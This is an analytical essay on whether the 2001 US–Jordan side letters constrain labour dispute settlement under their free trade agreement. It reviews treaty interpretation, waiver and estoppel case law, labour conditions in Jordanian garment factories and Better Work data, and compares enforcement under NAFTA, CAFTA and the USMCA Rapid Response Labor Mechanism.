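The letters can affect how a panel reads the treaty even if they are not binding. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(2), the context includes any agreement that all the parties made "in connection with the conclusion of the treaty", and any document that one party made in that connection and the others accepted as related to the treaty. Article 31(3) also requires the interpreter to consider later agreements between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application, and later practice that shows they agree on what it means.

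Zoellick and Muasher exchanged their letters nine months after signature and nearly five months before entry into force. If a treaty is concluded once its text is final, as the International Law Commission held in its 2018 work on later agreements and practice, the letters came too late for Article 31(2). But the Convention's section headed "Conclusion of treaties" also contains the rules on ratification, which suggests that conclusion can last until each state has consented to be bound. Congress had not yet voted in July 2001, and the governments exchanged the letters largely to win its approval. A panel could reasonably find that this connects the letters with the treaty's conclusion.

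Letters that came too late for Article 31(2) could count as a later agreement under Article 31(3), which makes the choice between the two paragraphs less important. Under either one, the two governments must have shared an understanding of the treaty. That understanding need not be a binding agreement. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife 2026), a statement by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, reports that some members made this point about subsequent practice. Two identical letters on the same day are fairly good evidence that the governments shared some understanding, though not that it concerned the meaning of a particular clause.

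Jordan's obvious argument would be based on the word "appropriate", which appears both in the letters and in Article 17's phrase "appropriate and commensurate measure". Jordan could argue that the two governments, by calling consultations appropriate, had agreed that a punitive tariff is not appropriate.

The rest of the phrase in Article 17 makes it hard to accept that further consultations are the only permitted measure. A "commensurate" measure has to be proportionate to something, presumably the harm done, and it makes very little sense to describe a round of consultations that way, as one could a tariff. Article 17 also allows the measure only after the consultations, the Joint Committee and the panel have failed to produce a solution, so limiting it to more talks would leave the clause with almost no effect. A panel could more plausibly use the letters to support the more modest reading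 that a tariff is appropriate only when gentler measures would not work. That would affect the choice of remedy but not the right to bring a complaint.

### Giving up the right to complain

A valid waiver would bar the complaint itself under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), but the Commission's commentary requires the waiving statement or conduct to be unequivocal. States usually waive claims that have already arisen. The letters concern any difference that might arise during the life of the treaty, which gives a panel more reason to insist on clear words.

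The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its panels, twice considered whether a side agreement had removed a government's right to complain. In 2001, after years of fighting the United States and Ecuador over its banana import rules, the European Communities signed an Understanding with each of them on how to resolve the dispute, and promised to move to a tariff-only system by 2006. When both countries later challenged the new system, it argued that the Understandings had settled the matter. In *EC-Bananas III* (2008), the Appellate Body disagreed. It accepted that a government could give up its right to complain, either explicitly or by necessary implication, but it would not lightly assume this had happened, and the text had to show the intention clearly. Agreeing on a way to resolve a dispute did not mean giving up the right to complain if the solution failed.

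In *Peru-Agricultural Products* (2015), the text came closer to permitting the disputed measure. Peru charged extra duties on some farm imports when world prices were low. It had signed a free trade agreement with Guatemala under which it "may maintain" this system, but the agreement was not yet in force when Guatemala complained at the WTO. Peru argued that Guatemala had given up its right to complain and was acting in bad faith. The Appellate Body found no clear surrender of the right, since the agreement could mean that Peru may maintain the duties in a form that complied with WTO rules. It also rejected Peru's attempt to reach the same result through the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation, because interpretation could not be used to modify WTO law between two members. It doubted whether members could give up their rights to dispute settlement except when settling a particular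 dispute.

These rulings do not bind a panel under the Jordan agreement. The WTO has many members, which gave the Appellate Body a reason to resist private bargains. That reason does not apply to a bilateral treaty, and the United States and Jordan could abolish Article 17 by agreement. Still, the Appellate Body's demand for clear language is close to the general rule on waiver, and the letters are less clear than either text it ruled on.

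The South China Sea case is a closer match in one respect, because it involved a political document that encouraged talks. The Philippines brought a case against China in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part but argued in a published paper that the Philippines had agreed to settle such disputes by negotiation. It relied on the Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea, dated 4 November 2002 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2015), in which China and the South-East Asian states "undertake to resolve" their disputes through friendly consultations and negotiations.

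The declaration uses the verb "undertake", which is stronger than any wording in the Jordan letters except, perhaps, "will make every effort". The tribunal still found that the declaration was a political document and did not bind its signatories to a method of settling disputes. According to Abdel Wahab, the tribunal asked whether the text showed "a clear intention to establish rights and obligations", judging by its terms, the circumstances and the parties' later conduct. Chinese officials had themselves described the declaration as political, which weakened China's case. The tribunal also held that the declaration would not have blocked the claim even if it had been binding, because it did not clearly exclude other procedures.

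Some authority points the other way. In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2000), an arbitral tribunal held that a fisheries treaty between Australia, New Zealand and Japan excluded compulsory proceedings under the law of the sea convention, although no clause of that treaty expressly excluded them. The South China Sea tribunal declined to follow this ruling. Even if the tuna tribunal was right, it was interpreting the dispute clause of a binding treaty, so its ruling gives little support to an argument based on a letter of expectations.

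### The case from good faith and reliance

Jordan would do better to argue that the United States had led it to rely on the letter. In *Nuclear Tests*, the ICJ derived the binding force of France's statements from good faith, because other states were entitled to trust them. Zoellick wrote for "my Government", about a named treaty, in a letter that became public within days and helped the agreement pass the House. A government that used such a letter to get a treaty approved, then ignored the letter once the treaty was in force, would give its partner good reason to feel cheated.

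The legal doctrine behind this complaint is estoppel. According to the South China Sea tribunal, estoppel requires that a state made clear and consistent representations through someone with authority to speak for it. Because of those representations, another state must have acted to its own detriment or given the first state some benefit. The second state must also have been entitled to rely on the representations.

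The ICJ had applied a similar test to an argument very like Jordan's. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (1998), Nigeria argued that Cameroon had dealt with their border disputes through bilateral bodies for at least 24 years and could not suddenly go to court. As Abdel Wahab quotes the ruling, estoppel would arise only if Cameroon had "consistently made it fully clear" that it would use bilateral avenues alone, and if Nigeria had suffered by relying on this. The Court found that neither condition was met. The Jordan letters express a strong preference for bilateral avenues but do not describe them as the only ones.

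A state claiming reliance must also show that it acted differently because of the assurance. In *Malaysia/Singapore* (2008), Singapore cited a 1953 letter in which an official of Johor, now part of Malaysia, disclaimed ownership of a small island. Singapore admitted that the letter had given it no reason to change its behaviour, so its estoppel argument failed. The letter still counted in Singapore's favour as evidence that Johor did not think it owned the island, and Singapore won the island.

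Britain argued estoppel as a fallback against Rwanda. The majority did not need to decide the point, but Abdel Wahab did. Britain claimed that it would have ended the treaty before the April 2025 payment fell due if Rwanda had not agreed to forgo the money. Instead, it repealed the related British law as part of a larger bill, which came into force only in December 2025. Abdel Wahab found no evidence that Britain could or would have moved faster, and he noted that it did not change course even after Rwanda rejected the arrangement in February. In his view, Britain had merely continued with its plans and so had not relied on any assurance from Rwanda.

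Jordan would struggle to meet this test. It approved the agreement before the letters existed, so it could not have relied on them when it gave its approval. It later let the agreement enter into force, but it had wanted the agreement for years and would probably have done so without the letters. It could claim that it hired fewer labour inspectors because it expected no sanctions, but it would then be arguing that it relied on the letters to neglect its treaty duties.

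The United States has a better reliance argument against Jordan than Jordan has against the United States. Congress had seen Muasher's letter when it voted to lower tariffs for Jordan. If Jordan had later raised its own tariffs over American pollution rules, as Senator Gramm feared a partner might, Washington could have argued that it lowered its tariffs partly because of Jordan's assurance.

Even this argument has two serious weaknesses. First, an estoppel cannot give a state more than the original statement offered, and the letters offered only effort and an expectation. The second weakness concerns what either government was entitled to believe. Senator Baucus and Representative Levin had both said in Congress that the letters left the treaty unchanged, and their speeches were in the public record before the agreement entered into force. A Jordanian minister who read them would have had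 little reason to think that the United States had permanently given up formal claims.

Good faith cannot fill these gaps by itself. In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the ICJ held that good faith governs how states carry out their obligations but does not create an obligation where none exists. A panel could still apply good faith to the duties already in the treaty. A government that had written the 2001 letter and then demanded a panel without seriously attempting talks would appear to fall short of the duty in Article 16 to seek a settlement.

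### The International Law Commission's current work

Governments now use non-binding agreements so often that the International Law Commission (ILC) has been studying them since 2023. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, which are meant to clarify the law and do not prescribe new rules. According to *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026), their definition covers written agreements between states or international organisations that, "as such", create no rights or obligations and have no other binding effects under international law.

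Under the fourth draft conclusion, whether an agreement is binding depends on its participants' intention. They may state it expressly; otherwise, a lawyer has to infer it from various elements taken together. Under the fifth, an express statement that an agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention. Fife explained that the committee chose "normally" because other parts of the text might contradict the disclaimer, for example by providing for dispute settlement. Some members wanted such a disclaimer to create a presumption, but others opposed this. They also thought that the absence of a disclaimer should not imply that an agreement is binding.

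The 2001 letters contain no disclaimer, so a lawyer applying the draft conclusions would have to infer the governments' intention. The Commission has postponed its list of relevant elements until 2027. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (2026), Oyarzábal complained to his fellow members about this delay and suggested adopting a list immediately. He also doubted that later practice could turn a non-binding agreement into a treaty, and warned that governments might use such agreements to avoid the parliamentary approval required for treaties. Representative McDermott worried about side assurances for a similar reason in 2001.

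The words "as such" in the definition matter most for the Jordan letters. Fife told the Commission that these words allow a non-binding agreement to be legally relevant in other ways, such as in interpreting a treaty. Santalova reports that members were more cautious about estoppel and good faith, and expects a fuller debate in 2027. Oyarzábal had once argued for agreements with no legal effects, but later accepted that non-binding agreements can have indirect ones.

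### What the letters could do in a real complaint

Suppose a US administration accuses Jordan of failing to enforce its law against forced labour in export factories. It asks for consultations, as the letters recommend. If the talks and the Joint Committee fail to resolve the dispute, it asks for a panel, and Jordan objects that the letters prevent one. The panel should reject the objection because the United States promised to make every effort to avoid formal procedures and can show that it tried.

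Jordan would have a stronger argument if Washington had hurried through the talks or refused a reasonable offer of mediation. The panel might then criticise the United States or encourage the two sides to talk again. It could reach the same result under Article 16 without the letters, though the letters would make the criticism easier to write.

The letters are most likely to matter legally if the United States imposes a tariff after the panel has reported. Jordan could then argue that the tariff is not "appropriate" because Washington did not use a milder measure that was available. But nobody would have to approve the tariff in advance, and the panel would already have finished its work. Jordan would probably have to start a new dispute about the tariff under Article 17, and its own letter promised that it would first make every effort to avoid one.

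## What happened in Jordan after the letters

Five years after the letters, American unions and textile makers asked the US government to open dispute settlement over abuses in Jordanian clothing factories. This was almost exactly the kind of complaint the labour clause was meant to handle. The government chose talks and aid instead, and some conditions in the factories later improved a great deal. How much of the improvement can be credited to cooperation depends on when it came, which abuses it covered and what caused it.

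### What officials knew before 2006

Many of Jordan's clothing exporters operated in special areas called Qualifying Industrial Zones. *U.S. Union, Business Group Slam Jordan Sweatshops* (Mekay, 2006) reports that Washington launched the zones in 1998 and that their goods enter the United States duty- and quota-free if at least 8% of the content comes from Israel. The zones therefore had access to the American market before the free trade agreement. Most of their workers were migrants whom the factories brought in under contract from other Asian countries.

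Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, later reviewed USTR and State Department files on labour in Jordan. GAO (2009) found that some American officials knew of possible problems in the zones as early as 2001, the year of the letters. A former official who worked on the labour negotiations told the auditors that Jordan's laws had fallen short in some respects, but that the United States had not required changes.

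In 2004 the Labor Department listed the weaknesses in Jordan's labour protections at USTR's request. Jordan's estimated 125,000 registered foreign workers had no right to organise, bargain collectively or join a union, and the minimum wage was at poverty level. US agencies discussed the problems with serious concern that year, but the files show no further discussion for almost two years.

From 2002 the United States paid about $2.4 million for two International Labour Organization (ILO) projects, one of which was partly meant to strengthen Jordan's labour inspectorate. The treaty's Joint Committee also discussed labour in 2004. But GAO concluded that neither government did much about the known weaknesses before mid-2006. This counts against Representative Thomas's defence of the letters, because for more than four years after the treaty took effect, the cooperation he had promised hardly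 reached the factories with the worst abuses.

### The report and the complaint of 2006

In May 2006 the National Labor Committee, an American advocacy organisation, published a report on the zones. It described passports confiscated by factory managers, shifts of 12 to 20 hours and occasionally more than 48, wages withheld for up to six months, threats of deportation, and physical and sexual abuse.

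Jordan did not deny the problem. It began its own investigation and asked the US government to fund an independent one. The contractor confirmed widespread violations of Jordanian law, including involuntary overtime of two or more hours a day and pay below the minimum wage. Some of the other abuses occurred in only a few factories.

In September the largest American union confederation, the AFL-CIO, filed a complaint with USTR jointly with the National Textile Association, which represents manufacturers. According to Mekay, no business association had formally joined a labour complaint under a trade agreement before. The two organisations argued that Jordan's laws did not meet international standards and that its government had failed to enforce the laws it had.

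The second argument was legally much stronger. The contractor had found large-scale violations of Jordan's own wage and overtime rules in factories that exported to the United States. This is close to what a complaining government must show under the binding duty in Article 6.4(a), although Jordan could have replied that it had too few inspectors and had allocated them reasonably. The first argument depended on the softer duty to "strive" for better laws. The ban on migrants joining unions came under that duty because a government that denies a right in its own law does not breach a duty to enforce that law.

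### How Washington answered

USTR's spokeswoman told Mekay that the office took such allegations very seriously and was discussing them with Jordan, which American officials described as "very receptive". GAO reports that USTR did not formally consider the complaint for investigation. USTR promised to keep working with Jordanian officials, companies, unions and the ILO, and to "keep open all options available under the FTA" if the problems continued.

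USTR told GAO that the United States had not pursued formal consultations or dispute settlement, over labour or any other issue, under the agreement with Jordan or the three others in the audit. USTR's announcements about Jordan in 2013 and 2014 describe plans and meetings but no complaint under Article 17. The enforcement duty therefore became a dormant clause, one that stays in force but nobody enforces through its formal procedure despite credible reports of breach.

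A gap in American complaint procedures made inaction easier. In December 2004 the U.S. Department of Labor had proposed rules for handling public complaints under the labour chapters of trade agreements. The AFL-CIO objected that the list of agreements left out Jordan's. The comment period closed in February 2005, so the objection must have come well before the scandal. Three months after the complaint, the department replied in its *Notice of Reassignment of Functions of Office of Trade Agreement Implementation* (2006) that it had left Jordan out because the department was not the designated contact point for that agreement's labour provisions.

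Because of the omission, a union complaining about Jordan had to go to USTR instead, where the new rules did not apply. Those rules normally gave the department 60 days to decide whether to accept a complaint and another 180 to publish a report, though it could extend both periods.

### Whether the letters influenced the decision

None of these official explanations mentions the letters. The spokeswoman cited discussions, the Labor Department cited a missing designation, and GAO blamed low priority, a shortage of money and the lack of any requirement to monitor a partner's compliance. GAO's account of the government's files on Jordan does not mention the letters either. This omission is useful but limited evidence, because the auditors were assessing how agencies had managed the agreements and had no particular reason to look for a side letter's influence.

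USTR clearly remembered the letters, because it cited them in its 2005 campaign for CAFTA, but it did so to contrast two treaties, not to explain why it would refuse a complaint. Its promise a year later to keep all options open also suggests that it did not think the letters had ruled any out, which agrees with Senator Baucus's reading.

USTR's actions in 2006 were nevertheless very close to what the letters recommended. It talked to Jordan, brought in outside bodies and avoided sanctions. A government that simply wanted to avoid a quarrel with an ally would probably have done the same, so the resemblance does not show why USTR acted as it did.

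The absence of formal consultations is more informative. The letters recommended consultations, so Washington could have taken this first step under Article 17 without departing from them. Its failure to do so suggests a wider reluctance, although a formal request would also have started the 60-day period that leads towards a panel, which the letters did discourage. The public record therefore fits ordinary enforcement discretion at least as well as the view that the letters held Washington back.

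### What the governments did instead

Jordan acted fairly quickly once the abuses were public. Its embassy said that by late September 2006 the government had closed five factories in three months, moved more than 1,000 workers out of 14 factories that had broken the law, and increased the number of inspectors from 80 to 180. The government also set up a hotline for migrant workers and a voluntary code of conduct for factories.

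Changing the law took longer. According to GAO, the government had a reform package ready in late 2006 but sent it to parliament only in June 2008. Parliament passed some of it, including coverage of farm workers, but did not give foreign workers the right to organise and join unions. Jordanian officials had told American officials for years that this reform would come "soon".

American aid was also slow. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) eventually committed $4.186 million to the problems in the zones, as follows:

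| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Independent assessment of the factories, 2006 | $442,000 |
| Advice to the labour ministry and its inspectors, from 2007 | $1,044,000 |
| Launch of the Better Work Jordan factory programme, 2008 | $2,700,000 |

USAID and the embassy did not commit most of this money until USTR asked them to in mid-2007, more than a year after the report. The State Department attributed part of the delay to the ILO, which had first proposed the factory programme in November 2006 but wanted Jordan to reform its laws before going ahead.

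Formal contacts on labour were intermittent. The two governments created a working group in 2006, and a Labor Subcommittee first met in September 2009. It met again almost five years later, according to USTR's *Joint Statement of the Labor Subcommittee* (2014).

Between those meetings, the governments agreed an Implementation Plan, which USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Ron Kirk Announces Agreements* (2013) presented together with principles on investment and information technology. The plan reaffirmed Jordan's commitment to enforce its labour laws and dealt with three problems facing foreign workers: anti-union discrimination, poor accommodation, and sexual harassment and gender discrimination. The governments intended to follow it up through the subcommittee, which did not meet for another 17 months. The joint statement from that meeting reports "in-depth discussions" and a public session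 but gives no results for any of the three problems.

In December 2013 the U.S. Labor Department also signed a memorandum with Jordan on setting priorities for cooperation. The department's web page *ILAB in Jordan* mentions this memorandum and the 2014 meeting but nothing later. It gives no sign of the regular engagement the governments had promised, though it may be out of date.

### What Better Work Jordan found in the factories

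The best evidence on conditions comes from Better Work Jordan, which the ILO runs with the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. Both governments asked for the programme, and it has assessed factories since 2009. Assessors typically visit for two days to meet managers and workers, review documents, and look at the factory and its dormitories, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Better Work 2017 report finds forced labour, abuses of freedom of association* (2017).

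The results come as non-compliance rates. A rate is the share of factories with at least one violation under a given heading, so a factory that holds one worker's passport counts the same as a factory that holds 500. Better Work Jordan's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives these rates:

| Heading | 2009 | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, such as restricted movement or confiscated passports | 73% | 8% | 1% | 5% |
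| Wage information, use and deductions | 73% | 39% | 47% | 29% |
| Worker accommodation | 87% | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| Freedom to form and join unions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fall in coercion is the programme's most impressive result, but its size is uncertain. Better Work's *Impact brief*, with figures from 2013, reports that compliance on coercion had improved by 19% since 2009 and that 11% of factories were still in breach. This implies a starting rate of roughly 25% to 30%, far below the 2009 figure of 73%. That figure may cover only the first 20 or so factories, while the brief seems to compare results from successive visits to each factory. Both sources show a large improvement, and a survey of workers supports this. In 2012, 94% said they had control of their own passports, up 19 percentage points from 2010.

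Pay also became more reliable. In 2024 only 1% of factories broke the minimum-wage rules and 9% broke the rules on overtime pay. But a factory can comply fully while paying much less than other Jordanian employers must, because the garment industry has a lower minimum wage. In 2024 it was 220 dinars a month, when the national minimum was 260. In 2025 the garment minimum rose to 230 dinars and the national minimum to 290, which widened the gap from 40 dinars to 60. Employers may pay migrants 100 of the 230 dinars in food and lodging.

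Every factory has always failed the test on unions, whatever its managers do, because Jordanian law permits only one union structure. The problem has changed since 2008, when migrants had no legal right to join a union. In 2024 the assessors found that 74% of factories had workers sign a union membership form with their contract without making clear that they could refuse. The union then signed the 2025 wage agreement without consulting its members. The agreement gave Jordanian workers a pay rise that excluded migrants who already earned 230 dinars or more.

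Several other problems persisted or returned. In 2024, the programme found verbal abuse in 47% of factories, compared with about a third in the early assessments. More than half broke the limit of four hours' overtime a day, up from 27% a year earlier, when orders had been low. Migrants worked over 58 hours a week on average. The programme also recorded 14 cases of its most serious violations, up from three in 2023. Its 2024 findings included six cases of forced labour in five factories, and three of the cases involved confiscated passports.

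Part of the deterioration reflects stricter tests. The finding on union forms came from a new standard, and new safety rules raised the non-compliance rates for health and safety. The set of factories also changed. The programme covered 59 factories in 2013 and assessed 67 in 2015–16. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Better Work Jordan releases its 2018 annual report on Jordanian garment factories* gives 74 for 2017, about 93% of participants. Better Work (2023) reports on 86, and the number was 76 in 2024. Coverage of the exporters was good in the later years, but small changes between years mean little because one factory could change a rate by more than a percentage point.

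Short visits probably miss some abuses too. Over the programme's history, formal assessments documented only two cases of sexual harassment, yet more than 18% of workers in its surveys reported concerns about it. *Life behind Jordan's garment factories* (Ndure, August 2026) reports on a University of Nottingham study of how the industry controls workers far beyond the factory floor. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Social audits fail to capture restrictive and unsafe conditions* raises a similar concern about factory audits in general. Better Work's assessors also visit dormitories, so the criticism applies less to them than to auditors who see only the production lines.

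### Where the improvements came from

The trade agreement helped most clearly by making factory monitoring hard to avoid. Since 2010, every garment factory exporting under the agreement has had to join Better Work Jordan. Exporters therefore had reason to admit assessors, but because they wanted access to the American market, not because of the threat of a labour complaint. USTR also helped by asking USAID for money in 2007. The unions' complaint may have prompted that request, though the news coverage had already embarrassed both governments.

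The Implementation Plan explains little of the fall in coercion, most of which had happened by 2013. There was less progress on the issues the plan covered. Accommodation improved slowly, and 26% of factories breached gender discrimination standards in 2024, mostly because migrant women had undergone pregnancy tests during recruitment. Assessors cited only 1% of factories for interfering with unions or discriminating against union members, but this is weak evidence that workers are free to organize, because the law allows only one union.

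Buyers seem to have influenced factory conditions a good deal. Better Work Jordan attributes the better dormitories partly to pressure from brands and concern for reputation. It also assesses a few chemical, engineering and plastics factories, which export to the European Union under a separate scheme and have few international buyers. Progress there has been slow, which the programme attributes to managers not facing the pressure that clothing brands exert. The programme assessed only five such factories in 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that trade access and inspections achieve less without pressure from buyers.

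Other gains came from the monitoring, during which assessors helped factories simplify their payrolls, and from the industry's collective agreement, which required payslips in a language workers understood. American aid and Jordan's labour ministry paid for much of the early work. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes precisely, because exporters had to join the programme, which left no similar group outside it for comparison.

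The figures support a narrower claim than Thomas's. Once it had money and inspectors, cooperation worked reasonably well against abuses that a factory manager could stop and a foreign buyer would notice. It did much less for union rights, which only Jordan's government and parliament could change.

### The funding cut of 2025 and the import bans of 2026

On 2 June 2025 the senior UN official in Jordan praised Better Work Jordan for achieving "high impact with modest resources" (UN Jordan, *UN Resident Coordinator Opening Remarks*, 2025). Twenty days later the programme paused its operations because of a funding cut (Better Work, 2025). Labour inspectors had by then learned its methods and had carried out almost half of the 2024 assessments themselves. But the pause exposed a weakness of substituting cooperation for enforcement, because a monitoring programme, unlike a treaty clause, may stop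 when its budget runs out.

On 23 June 2026, a year and a day after the pause, the United States ordered customs officers at every American port to detain clothing made by two Jordanian factories, Needle Craft and Casual Wear Apparel. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Withhold Release Orders (WROs) on Garments Produced in Jordan* (2026) lists seven indicators of forced labour, including confiscated passports, withheld wages, threats, and physical and sexual violence. Most of them also appeared in the report of May 2006. Singsit's *US Customs detains Columbia, Under Armour Jordan suppliers on labour abuse* (2026) reports that the two factories supplied Under Armour and Columbia, so having well-known buyers had not been enough to prevent the alleged abuses.

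The agency needed only reasonable suspicion to issue the orders, and importers can still try to prove that the goods were made without forced labour. The orders covered two factories, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. They do show that the US government was willing to stop imports from Jordan over labour abuses, at least on a small scale.

The orders rest on an American law that bans imports made with forced labour, not on the free trade agreement, which the agency's notice does not mention. They do not contradict the 2001 letters, because the letters' sentence on blocking trade covers only the use of the agreement's own dispute procedures. Mondaq's *CBP Issues Two New WROs Against Jordan Garment Factories* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, points out that duty-free status gave the factories no protection. The law is narrower than the agreement's labour clause because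 it targets only goods made with forced labour. It could not be used against a government that neglects its minimum wage or its safety inspections.

Jordan responded within weeks, signing a letter of intent with the ILO in July for a three-month emergency programme and a longer one running until January 2028. It set aside its own money for them. Alwakeel News' *الحكومة و"العمل الدولية" توقعان خطاب نوايا لدعم العمل اللائق* reports that the emergency programme gives special attention to the two factories under American orders. By comparison, after the 2006 scandal, 15 months passed between the ILO's first proposal and the American grant that launched Better Work Jordan.

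The contrast suggests that losing access to the American market made Jordan act faster than talks had, as Representative Levin would have predicted. But the ILO already had years of experience in these factories by 2026 and had been discussing further work there since the pause. Jordan also had the new reciprocal trade agreement of July 2026 to protect.

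## How clauses without such letters have been used

The United States never brought a formal labour case against Jordan. If the 2001 letters were the reason, similar clauses without letters should have produced more cases. No letter of this kind is publicly known for NAFTA, CAFTA or the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, so their record offers a rough comparison.

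### Complaints that stopped at ministers

In the 14 years to 2008, unions and other groups filed 34 cases under NAFTA's labour agreement, according to Human Rights Watch. Fourteen reached consultations between ministers, and none reached a panel. American officials had received only 23 labour complaints under all US trade agreements, concerning four countries. Yet 13 countries had agreements with labour clauses by then, and the ILO and the State Department had documented repeated failures to enforce labour law in at least ten of them.

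Under the terms of NAFTA's labour agreement itself, a complaint about union rights had little prospect of reaching a panel, however determined the governments were. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a briefing on labour provisions, explains that the full dispute procedure covered only persistent failures to enforce laws on health and safety, child labour or the minimum wage. Disputes over the right to organise could go only to cooperation and talks.

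NAFTA's commercial clauses also fell out of use. A government facing a complaint could stop a panel from forming, and Claussen reports in *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions* that no NAFTA panel formed between the late 1990s and 2020. The Jordan agreement may have the same weakness. So may many others, because only 17% of trade agreements outside the WTO let a third party appoint panel members when the governments cannot agree.

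Formal disputes are rare under trade agreements. Of the 727 agreements in the database Claussen uses, 46%, or about 330, provide for arbitration. Before 2020, fewer than twenty disputes between governments were known to have ended in a panel decision. More than a dozen cases have followed, partly because the WTO's Appellate Body has stopped working. Many agreements have committees of officials who may settle a problem before it becomes a dispute, so the low numbers do not mean that governments ignored every breach. With so few disputes overall, the lack of one under the Jordan agreement looks fairly ordinary.

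The labour record improved only slightly after 2008. GAO's *Free Trade Agreements* (2014) found that the Labor Department had since accepted five complaints, about Bahrain, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Honduras and Peru, and resolved only the one about Peru. Only the Guatemala complaint led to a panel. On average, the department exceeded its six-month limit for reporting on a complaint by almost nine months. Union officials abroad often did not understand how to file a complaint. The agencies systematically monitored only a few priority countries, which their officials attributed to a lack of resources.

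### The case against Guatemala

The AFL-CIO and six Guatemalan unions filed their complaint in 2008, under a clause of CAFTA with nearly the same wording as the enforcement duty in the Jordan agreement. In 2011 the United States requested a panel, accusing Guatemala of failing to enforce its laws on union rights and acceptable working conditions. The case paused after Guatemala agreed to an enforcement plan in 2013, but the United States resumed it in 2014 after deciding that Guatemala had not carried out the plan. The panel reported in 2017, about nine years after the complaint.

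The United States had to prove that Guatemala had failed to enforce its laws, that the failures formed "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", and that they occurred "in a manner affecting trade". It succeeded on the first point. The panel found failures concerning 74 workers at eight worksites, according to *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (Ortino, 2021).

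The main difficulty was the requirement that a failure to enforce labour laws affect trade. Guatemala argued that the United States had to show a change in prices or trade flows. The United States replied that it needed to show only a change in the conditions of competition, and that demanding proof of actual trade effects would be unreasonable in a labour dispute. The panel rejected both positions. It accepted that Guatemala's test would often make proof practically impossible. If one country stopped enforcing its labour laws and firms in another cut their own wages to compete, trade flows might not change. But the panel held that a failure did not affect trade merely because the employer was an exporter. The failure had to give an employer engaged in trade some competitive advantage.

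The panel therefore asked whether each company exported or competed with imports, how the lack of enforcement had affected it, and whether that effect was enough to give it an advantage. The companies worked in shipping, clothing and rubber. The United States met the test for only one, a clothing manufacturer called Avandia. Failing to enforce the law at one company did not amount to a sustained or recurring course of inaction, so the whole claim failed.

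The panel also had no rules for examining witnesses or testing documents, and Claussen reports that it gave little or no weight to several redacted statements that lacked detail or corroboration. This is a serious problem in labour cases, where witnesses may fear losing their jobs if they are named.

Ortino thinks the panel was right to look at competition but wrong to require an actual advantage, as it apparently did, when a potential one should be enough. He also finds the report ambivalent, because the panel accepted that an advantage could sometimes be inferred from the likely consequences of a failure.

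The 2017 ruling came eleven years after the 2006 complaint about Jordan, so it cannot explain why Washington declined to act on that complaint. An effect on trade would probably have been easier to show in the Jordan complaint, because withholding overtime pay directly lowers an exporter's costs. Since 2017, though, any official considering a case against Jordan has had to take into account the precedent of a case that Washington lost after nine years.

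The only labour case to reach a panel before the USMCA arose under an agreement without such a letter, as critics of the letters can fairly point out. But no other complaint under an agreement without a letter reached a panel.

### The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism

The USMCA's ordinary dispute procedure between governments covers its labour chapter. The agreement also has a much faster procedure, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, for individual workplaces in the United States and Mexico. This mechanism covers only the rights to organise and bargain collectively.

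A case usually begins with a petition, typically from a Mexican union. The U.S. Code's *Petition process* section requires a committee of American officials to review the petition within 30 days and decide whether there is credible evidence that the workplace has denied workers their rights. The United States can then ask Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish the investigation, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker kept by an association of trade-compliance professionals. If Mexico finds a problem, the two governments normally agree on a plan to fix it. If they disagree, a panel of independent labour experts can examine the workplace. The United States may eventually put tariffs or penalties on the workplace's goods, and can in some cases block imports from repeat offenders.

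Pressure on the company can start well before that. On 13 October 2026, the US Trade Representative asked Mexico to investigate Carolina Performance Fabrics, a textile maker. On the same day he suspended the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods, so importers did not know how much duty they would owe.

El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026) reports that an official register listed 52 cases by 12 November 2026. A week later, the newspaper's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026) reported a new American request about a maker of plastic goods and Christmas decorations.

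Other counts differ. In August the Congressional Research Service counted about 40 American cases, six of which had involved a panel. Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) gives 51 cases by late October and five panels. Some of the higher totals may include Canadian complaints, which come under a parallel mechanism. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because Vanguardia attributes its figure to USTR. On any count, the mechanism has produced more cases in about five years than NAFTA's labour agreement did in 14.

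The cases have also benefited workers. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) covers the first 37 cases, up to June 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the 32 that had ended led to the reinstatement of workers dismissed for union activity. Five companies agreed to recognise and bargain with the union that had complained. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* identifies ten cases in which workers formed independent unions and then negotiated substantially better wages. USTR (2024) reported that at least 154 dismissed workers at one facility received more than $600,000 in back pay.

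Most cases end without a panel, and some end quickly. The request about Volkswagen's plant in Puebla was made in May 2024, an agreement followed in July and the case was resolved in August, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Even panel cases have moved much faster than the one against Guatemala. Three unions filed a petition about the San Martín mine in May 2023, and the panel decided the case the following April, according to the Trade and Manufacturing Monitor's *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision* (2024). Mexico won because the panel found that it lacked jurisdiction. Later panels found denials of rights at a call-centre company, Atento Servicios, in August 2025 and at the Camino Rojo mine in March 2026. USTR (2026) announced that the panel had found the denial at Camino Rojo "severe".

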